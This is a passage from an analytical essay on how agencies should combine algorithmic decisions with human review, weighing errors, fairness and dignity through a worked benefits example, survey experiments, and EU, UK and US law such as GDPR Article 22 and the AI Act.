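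The agency could instead let claimants appeal to a person when the algorithm refuses them. This person corrects 80 per cent of the wrong refusals that claimants appeal, which is better than hurried staff do, because there are fewer cases to review and claimants explain what went wrong. But only 30 per cent of the wrongly refused people in group A appeal, compared with 70 per cent in group B. The appeals therefore correct 48 errors in group A (200 × 0.3 × 0.8) and 112 in group B.

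Finally, staff could review every refusal but no approvals. They would then read 2,400 cases instead of 10,000. Suppose they correct half of the wrong refusals.

| Wrong refusals | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Staff review every claim | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Appeal on request | 152 | 88 | 240 |
| Staff review every refusal | 100 | 100 | 200 |

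Both groups do better with appeals than they would if staff reviewed every claim, but appeals also create a gap of 64 between them. The agency would do better to find out why so few people in group A appeal than to close the gap by abolishing appeals, which would help nobody and leave 160 more people without money they are owed.

Reviewing every refusal also closes the gap. Because staff never touch an approval, they cannot add wrong refusals, however careless they are. This arrangement beats appeals in total if staff correct more than 40 per cent of the errors, although group B does worse than with appeals unless they correct at least 56 per cent. (The table leaves out wrong approvals. Reviewers would also let through some people who aren't entitled.)

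### Dignity as a limit

Some people think an agency may not deny someone a human decision in order to reduce errors, just as a court may not skip a trial because the evidence makes a conviction nearly certain. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) defends a version of this view for judges, doctors and others who owe duties to particular people. Susienka thinks someone sentenced to life in prison, or refused cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what this means for their life, even if human experts agree that the AI decided correctly. In Susienka's view, people who hand over such decisions also lose something, because they stop taking responsibility for one another.

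Applied strictly to the example, the limit requires staff to review every claim. That produces 260 more wrong refusals than appeals would, and those 260 people have dignity too. A defender can reply that making an honest mistake about someone is less disrespectful than never considering them. This is persuasive if reviewing every claim causes five extra mistakes, but much less so if it causes 260. A limit that outcomes can never outweigh would still require staff to review every claim if doing so caused 2,600.

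A narrower limit is easier to defend. Hardly anyone feels insulted when a machine approves their claim, so the right could cover only refusals. Staff would then review every refusal, which in this example also leaves the fewest errors. Most of the strict limit's disadvantage comes from giving people human decisions they had no reason to want.

Whether appeals would satisfy the limit depends on why people don't appeal. Someone who understands the offer and declines it has given up the right voluntarily, unlike someone who could not follow the letter.

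Susienka concludes that a right to a human decision exists in "at least some high-stakes cases", and that public deliberation should settle which ones. This is much narrower than a limit on every decision an agency makes.

### Everything on one scale

Another approach is to treat dignity, fairness and accuracy as benefits of different sizes and choose the option with the largest total. The U.S. Supreme Court used a similar method in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide whether the government could stop someone's disability payments before holding a hearing with evidence. It considered what the person stood to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost. It ruled that the government did not have to hold the hearing first.

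The best argument for a single scale is that agencies make these trade-offs anyway, and a scale forces them to state how much of one good they would give up for another. In the example, reviewing every claim gives about 9,800 more people a human decision than appeals do, if only wrongly refused people appeal. It also causes 260 more wrong refusals, so it is better only if one wrong refusal is less bad than denying about 38 people a human decision. Someone who wants to abolish appeals because of the gap must think that each unit of the gap is at least 2.5 times as bad as a wrong refusal (160 ÷ 64). People can dispute these numbers more easily than an official's claim to have "balanced" the considerations.

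Soon after the ruling, Mashaw objected in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* that the Court's test stresses questions of technique over those of value. Under the test, a hearing counts mainly as a way to avoid errors, so one that never changed a result would count for almost nothing, even if it mattered a great deal to claimants. An agency could add dignity to the list, but it would need a figure for it, like the 38 above, and nobody knows how to measure dignity. Officials might choose the figure that gives the answer they already wanted.

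Legal scholars also disagree about what makes a decision "better". *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) finds support in Huq's work for the idea that people have a claim to the best available decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, replies that we may not know what "better" means. Someone can know every relevant fact and still be unsure what they ought to do, which philosophers call normative uncertainty. Cox argues that designers cannot solve this by picking one objective and building it into a machine.

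Suppose an official thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that only errors matter and a 30 per cent chance that a hearing also matters a great deal. Two systems make the same number of errors at the same cost, but only one includes a hearing. The official should choose that one, because it is no worse on the first view and much better on the second. The aim of minimising errors would give no reason to prefer it. Even if the hearing caused one extra error in 10,000 cases, the official might reasonably accept that, because the loss on the first view would be small compared with the gain on the second.

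This is a good argument against fixing the weights permanently, but less clearly one against weighing, because the official is still comparing gains and losses. An agency that is unsure of its weights can check whether it would make the same choice under different ones. For instance, reviewing every refusal leads to fewer errors than reviewing every claim, and it gives a human decision to everyone who would otherwise be refused. Only someone who values human *approvals* highly would choose to review every claim.

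### A minimum for grave decisions

An agency could also set a minimum of human involvement for decisions that threaten someone's liberty, family, home or main income, and otherwise choose based on outcomes. If the benefit in the example is the claimant's main income, the agency might require a person to consider each case before a refusal takes effect. Reviewing every claim and reviewing every refusal would both meet that minimum, and the agency would choose to review refusals because that leaves 200 errors instead of 500. If the benefit is a small heating voucher, the minimum wouldn't apply, but the agency might still offer appeals because they reduce errors from 400 to 240.

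Having people decide grave cases, such as detention, and algorithms decide minor ones, such as parking permits, puts people's time where the argument from dignity is strongest. But mistakes also do the most damage in grave cases, and this rule leads to more of them if judges detain more harmless people than an algorithm would.

The objection is weaker when the human can only change a decision in the affected person's favour, as when staff review only refusals. Agencies can't always arrange this without harming somebody else. A social worker who cancels an investigation may leave a child in danger, and a judge who releases a defendant may put a victim at risk. In such cases the minimum can do real harm, and its defenders have to say how much harm would be too much. Once they do, they are partly using the single scale, with a heavy weight on dignity. That seems reasonable for a prison sentence,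 as long as they admit they are doing it.

The agency also has to decide what counts as grave, and it has an interest in keeping that category small. A heating voucher may be minor for most claimants but essential for someone with no other money.

### What people say they would trade

Researchers can use a conjoint experiment to estimate how much weight people give to each feature of a choice. Participants choose repeatedly between two options whose features vary at random. Bansak and Paulson (2024) ran such an experiment with about 9,000 Americans for *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*. Each person compared ten pairs of decision-makers who decided either whether to release defendants before trial or whether to approve bank loans. The descriptions gave the rate of crime or loan default, and how often the decision-maker wrongly jailed or refused white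 people and people from minorities.

When people chose between a human and an algorithm with equal average performance, they chose the human 7.6 percentage points more often for bail decisions and 4.3 points more often for loan decisions. In the bail case, an algorithm could offset this preference if its decisions led to a crime rate 8 points lower. Greater fairness alone could not offset it, even if the algorithm eliminated the largest possible gap between groups.

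Fairness had the least influence of any factor in the experiment. People valued eliminating a 20-point racial gap in wrongful detention about as much as reducing both groups' rates by 3 points. If they applied the same weights to the benefits example, the gap that appeals create would cancel only about 7 per cent of appeals' advantage over reviewing every claim. But when Bansak and Paulson asked people directly, about a quarter called fairness their top priority, so perhaps people care about it less than they say. The descriptions also left people to work out the gap by comparing two numbers, although those who spent longer on the survey gave it no more weight.

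Other American research finds limits to how much accuracy people will give up for equality. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) found that support for algorithms with more equal effects fell sharply as those algorithms became less accurate than the alternative. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), people generally preferred accuracy to fairness, but not when the decision was about a job.

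Human involvement counted for much more among people who imagined being judged themselves. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hiring systems:

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 points |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 points |
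| Applicants can appeal to a human | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| The system explains its decision | 12.8 points |
| Independent experts check it for bias | 6.8 points |

Appeals didn't matter more to people when the system made more mistakes, which suggests that people value an appeal partly for its own sake and not only as a way to correct mistakes. But they may also have doubted that appeals would work in a bad system, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate implied.

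The job seekers only slightly preferred a human who saw every application to one who saw only those the AI had let through, a difference of 3 points. This preference did not grow when the AI wrongly rejected more people, even though only a human who sees every application can correct those mistakes.

In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,143 British people and found that accuracy and cost mattered more to them than human involvement when they chose systems for issuing permits. For visas, and for parking permits with fairly strict rules, people liked systems best when a human made 75 per cent of the decision. When officials had wide discretion over parking permits, people preferred a human share of no more than 25 per cent, perhaps because they trusted officials to apply a rule but not to decide who deserved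 a space. Human involvement also did little to make people accept an inaccurate system.

*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* tested related safeguards for algorithms that predict burglaries or skin cancer, in two German experiments with more than 3,000 people. Its conclusion that people would trade transparency for "small effectiveness gains" is questionable. In the first experiment, people valued letting the police see how a burglary algorithm works at about 4.5 percentage points of effectiveness, but the algorithms predicted only 5 to 15 per cent of burglaries, and an improvement from 5 to 9.5 per cent nearly doubles the number predicted. When the algorithms already detected 85 to 95 per cent of cases, people valued transparency at more than 6 points.

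### How far preferences should bind, and whose

Designers shouldn't apply these weights mechanically. The job seekers valued a human decision about as much as 19 fewer wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants. Among the 8,000 entitled claimants in the example, that would justify about 1,500 extra wrong refusals to keep a human decision. The job seekers seem unlikely to endorse this if someone showed them the 1,500 people. This calculation also extrapolates far beyond the choices they made. And the weights are averages, so a minority with strong views can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

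Some people prefer human decision-makers because they believe humans make fewer mistakes. In Bansak and Paulson's bail experiment, people who thought that humans were both fairer and better at preventing crime in real life chose the human 63 per cent of the time, while those who thought the same of algorithms chose the algorithm 56 per cent of the time. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of American food benefits, also found that beliefs shaped people's preferences more than performance data did. An agency that knows its real error rates should not give human involvement extra weight because people think humans err less, since that would count accuracy a second time, based on guesses.

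Preferences about respect deserve more deference, since the people affected can judge better than a designer what feels degrading. But most people who answer surveys are not the ones affected. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked Americans and Britons whether they would accept an AI that decided benefit claims faster but wrongly rejected more people. Respondents in a representative American sample would accept about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants were 5.9 points less willing than others, on a 100-point scale, to let the AI decide. Because they made up only a fifth of the sample, their reluctance lowered the average by little more than a point.

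Non-claimants also misjudged claimants' views. In a British sample with roughly equal numbers of each group, they overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 4.2 points, even when paid for accurate guesses. Knowing a claimant didn't seem to help. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were about right. These differences are modest, but they are a good reason to ask claimants directly instead of relying on sympathetic officials to imagine their views.

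The British benefits experiment also found that telling people about a right to appeal to a human made no detectable difference to whether they wanted the AI. People in the hiring and permit experiments did prefer systems that offered an appeal, perhaps because they compared systems with and without one side by side, while each participant in the benefits experiment saw only one version.

The wider public should still be heard, because it pays for the reviewers and its members may become victims of people a court releases. But a majority's indifference to a racial gap doesn't make the gap acceptable to the people it disadvantages, and Bansak and Paulson warn policymakers not to neglect fairness just because their respondents gave it little weight. Reviewers know best whether a proposed review is feasible in the time allowed. They also have jobs and reputations to protect, so they are better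 placed to advise on how to do reviews than on whether the agency needs them.

Designers can get more useful answers by giving people time and information. Nesta, a British innovation charity, ran 36 workshops with 281 members of the public and users of social care. Participants learned about two AI tools, including one that reduces social workers' paperwork, and recommended safeguards. The tools' developers accepted every recommendation. That is encouraging, although a paperwork tool is an easier test than one that helps decide whether a child stays at home.

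Where a human decision matters mainly to the person concerned, an agency may not need to go by people's average preference. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) found that views on AI in legal advice and mediation ranged from a strong preference for humans to a preference for AI, so no single arrangement will suit everyone. An agency could let each claimant choose. It would have to make asking for a human as easy as ticking a box on the claim form, and check who ticks it. Otherwise it would recreate the gap in appeals, where 30 per cent of one group appeal and 70 per cent of the other.

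## What laws require of human reviewers, and the case for institutional oversight

The European Union already gives people something like this choice, but usually only after an automated decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

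This mainly protects individuals. It serves their dignity by letting them get a hearing, and it can correct single errors. It does little to reduce gaps between groups, and it doesn't require an organisation to show that its reviewers improve decisions.

The word "solely" also leaves an obvious way to avoid the rule, which is to have somebody click "approve". European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidance in 2018. *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) explains that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, or the review is a "token gesture".

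According to Green, that guidance and the British regulator's both warn that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. But the rate of agreement is a poor test of a reviewer's independence. Suppose an algorithm gets 5 decisions in 100 wrong. A perfect reviewer would override those 5. A careless reviewer who overrode 20 decisions at random would look four times as independent, but would, on average, fix one mistake and add 19, leaving 23 errors. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an audit which found that Spanish police followed a tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence in 95 per cent of cases. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the officers were rubber-stamping the tool's assessments or the tool was usually right.

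In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that automated decisions, now prohibited with exceptions, would become permitted with conditions. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, so a bank with plenty of loan officers could more easily claim that it needs to automate loan refusals.

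Member states seem less keen. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on the package. Four days later, Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reported that the European Parliament still had no position. The Council and Parliament have to negotiate a final text before anything changes, so Article 22 still applies in its original form.

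### When the score is already the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some scores that a person acts on. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and treated the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

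The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency that could would have no obligation to the applicant.

The ruling mainly serves accountability, because the company that produces the score now has to answer for it. It also means that giving a person the final say doesn't always take a decision outside Article 22. It is less clear how closely people must follow a score for "strongly" to apply. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Colorado teams investigated about the same share of high- and low-scoring children, so their use of a score would probably not qualify. The test is how far people follow a score, so it doesn't require evidence that they are right when they depart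 from it.

### Overseers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats human oversight as a safety measure. Article 14 requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI, such as systems for screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination.

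As Corrêa and colleagues set out, the Act divides oversight between three parties. The supplier builds in technical measures for oversight, or specifies them for the organisation that will use the system. That organisation appoints overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system.

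Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Few laws mention a psychological tendency, so its inclusion is encouraging, but awareness alone may not help reviewers tell good advice from bad. The article does not mention algorithm aversion or selective adherence, although the recruiters and bankers in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment ignored their AI much more than they deferred to it.

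Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. Corrêa and colleagues argue that organisations using these systems have an implied duty to test the overseers' tasks, because only those organisations know the setting. This reading is sensible, but an organisation could dispute it.

The supplier chooses most of the oversight measures but may know little about where the system will run. Suppose a hospital buys a hiring tool that the supplier tested on nurses trained in Germany, but half of the hospital's applicants trained abroad. The hospital is better placed to see the problem, but the Act doesn't require the two to cooperate on oversight before the tool goes into use. The supplier must monitor its systems after selling them, and may discover the problem then.

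None of these duties applies yet. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the Council had approved amendments to the Act. The amendments took effect in July and, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

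### The United Kingdom and Washington State

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

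The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already developed this idea in 2020 guidance, which Green quotes. It said that a decision doesn't fall outside Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it". Reviewers must have the power to reject a recommendation, and must weigh it against all the other relevant information. The reform does more to provide redress for bad decisions than to prevent them. Someone refused a loan can get a human reviewer, but the Act doesn't require the lender to find out whether its reviewers improve its decisions.

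Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition, in force since July 2021, requires agencies to do more before they use a system. When a state or local agency uses facial recognition for decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or credit, those decisions must be "subject to meaningful human review" by people with training and the authority to change them. Before using the system, the agency must also publish a report for public comment and test the software in realistic conditions, but it does not have to test the reviewers. The tests are meant to promote accuracy and equal treatment, and the report to make the agency accountable.

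### Green's critique

Green surveyed 41 laws, court rulings and guidance documents and found the same omission. None requires an agency to test how well people and an algorithm work together before using the algorithm. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input.

Green first objects that people can't do what these policies expect. Restrictions on solely automated decisions have little effect in courts and child protection, where a person usually decides already. Giving people discretion to override an algorithm doesn't guarantee that they will use it well. The usual conditions for meaningful input (power to override, an understanding of the algorithm and attention to all the relevant facts) either fail to improve decisions or are very hard to meet. The task is also strange, because an agency often buys an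 algorithm because it believes the algorithm predicts better than its staff, then has the same staff check the predictions.

This objection is too sweeping. Staff in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges. More recently, Colorado's teams made better choices when they had a score, and a Wisconsin judge probably did better by departing from one. But these successes don't justify a general rule, which would also cover the many bail judges who did worse than their algorithm. The results vary too much for a legislature to assume that oversight will work.

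Green also objects that oversight rules help justify the use of flawed tools. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because the score is useful only if it changes sentences, and then it raises the worries about error and due process that the court had hoped to avoid.

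In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators may well have been sloppy, but blaming them was easier than explaining why the department used such a system.

Having good reviewers wouldn't fully answer this second objection, because sometimes a tool's purpose is wrong. If people correct the mistakes of a system that tracks everyone who attends a protest, the system becomes more intrusive and harder to oppose.

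### Justify the tool first, then ask the public

Green would make agencies prove their case before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. In the first stage, the agency writes a justification. Some uses are ruled out entirely. For the rest, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual discretion, and whether rigorous, open tests show that the algorithm is trustworthy:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
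|---|---|---|
| Algorithm not trustworthy | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| Algorithm trustworthy | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants to combine human judgment with an algorithm then needs evidence that the combination works. Green suggests inexpensive laboratory experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with staff. If the results are good, the agency can start using the tool, but it must keep tracking overrides and checking them for racial disparities. Without such evidence, the default assumption is that oversight doesn't work.

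In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval for surveillance technology, after a public meeting. Green suggests that state and federal agencies could adapt the procedure they use for new regulations. Under that procedure, an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains its response, but the check is weaker because the agency makes the final decision itself. TechDispatch also supports public evaluation and approval before deployment.

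The two stages would move accountability up to the people who choose the tool. After a failure, the main question would be why the agency adopted it rather than why a caseworker missed an error. This might have stopped Robodebt, because the agency would have had to publicly explain the legal basis for averaging people's incomes, and government lawyers had already warned that there wasn't one.

Part of Green's critique conflicts with the table. Green argues that if an algorithm leaves out something essential to a decision, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. The Colorado score leaves out the new allegation, so on this view the county should have stopped using the score. By the table's standard, the county could keep using the score if research showed a benefit, as the trial did. The table is the better guide because staff can sometimes supply what the algorithm leaves out.

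### Cost, expertise and people the system has already harmed

Good evidence is expensive because it requires large trials. Suppose staff wrongly refuse 10 per cent of entitled claimants, and an agency hopes that a tool will reduce this to 8 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, a randomised trial would need about 3,200 entitled claimants with the tool and 3,200 without it. To detect the same improvement within a group that makes up a tenth of claimants, it would need about 64,000 people in total. A small county could not run a trial that large, though a national agency could. Counties could run one together, but their staff may differ in workload and training. Laboratory experiments cost less, but people follow algorithms much more closely in some experiments than in others, so good results may not carry over to an office.

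Waiting for evidence can also do harm. Until there is evidence, people decide alone in most of the cases in Green's table, and they may decide less fairly than they would with the tool. In Colorado, children in the control group came to more harm than children whose scores staff could see. But nobody knew this before the trial, and the tool might have made things worse. An elected body could approve a limited trial first and decide on wider use once it had the results.

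Most city councillors also have little practice in judging error rates, and a software company can send more experts to a public meeting than benefit claimants can. An independent evaluator could check the technical evidence, leaving councillors to decide whether the agency should use such a tool and how serious each kind of error is. They might still care too little about a gap that hurts a minority, so anti-discrimination law has to apply whatever the council approves.

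The most serious objection to institutional oversight is that it doesn't give individuals redress. If an approved tool wrongly refuses 2 per cent of 10,000 entitled people, 200 people lose money they are owed, and a public meeting held two years earlier won't help them recover it. Green criticises review after the fact because it puts the burden on people who have already been harmed and who may lack the knowledge or means to request a review. That is true, but it is a reason to make review easier to get. Institutional oversight can keep bad tools out of use, but people will still need a way to challenge mistakes made by the tools that are approved.

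### Distrust, tests, monitoring and appeals

Other designs put the safeguard in different places:

| Design | Aim it serves best | What it leaves unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Green's justification and public approval | Legitimacy and accountability | A hearing and redress for individuals |
| Laux's rules for overseers | Accountability | A hearing before the decision |
| Mandatory tests of reviewers | Accurate and fair review | Dignity, and public consent to the tool |
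| Monitoring outcomes by group | Fairness between groups | Dignity, and redress for individuals |
| Review on appeal | Dignity and correction of single errors | People who don't appeal, and patterns across cases |

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from the concern that overseers may themselves be incompetent, biased or too close to their employer. He draws on democratic theory, in which institutions earn trust by guarding against officials' failures. According to TechDispatch's summary of the proposal, organisations would have to justify using a system and disclose how they oversee it, including any test results. Overseers would serve limited terms or rotate, decide collectively and have narrow mandates. People could challenge the oversight in court.

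These rules involve trade-offs. A reviewer with a two-year term has less time to grow loyal to a supplier, but may leave just after learning where the algorithm goes wrong. A second reviewer is most useful when they don't know what the first one decided, but reviewing each case twice from scratch doubles the work. TechDispatch also warns that the rules may fail in an organisation whose norms are biased, because the second reviewer may share the first one's prejudice.

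Airports already test their security screeners with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and tells screeners straight away whether they caught them. A law could require agencies to plant errors in the same way, for example by giving reviewers unfair recommendations about invented claimants from different groups. The agency would learn how often reviewers catch such errors, and whether they do so equally well for each group. But it could only plant errors that somebody had thought of, and it would learn little if reviewers could recognise the fake files.

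Monitoring can find problems that nobody thought to test for, but a simple random sample may include too few decisions about a small group. If a group accounts for 2 per cent of 50,000 decisions, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about 20 decisions about the group, so the agency should sample more of that group's decisions. To do that, it has to know who belongs to the group, and European law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. TechDispatch adds that sampling finds harm only after it has happened, and that people outside the sample may never learn of a mistake in their case.

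Appeals give people a hearing and a chance to have a wrong decision corrected. Their main weakness is that some groups appeal much less than others, as in the example of the 10,000 claims. An agency can reduce this problem by using successful appeals to find errors that also affected other people. If 30 people win because the software counted their wages twice, the agency should fix the software, search its records for everyone else with the same error, and pay them without waiting for an appeal.
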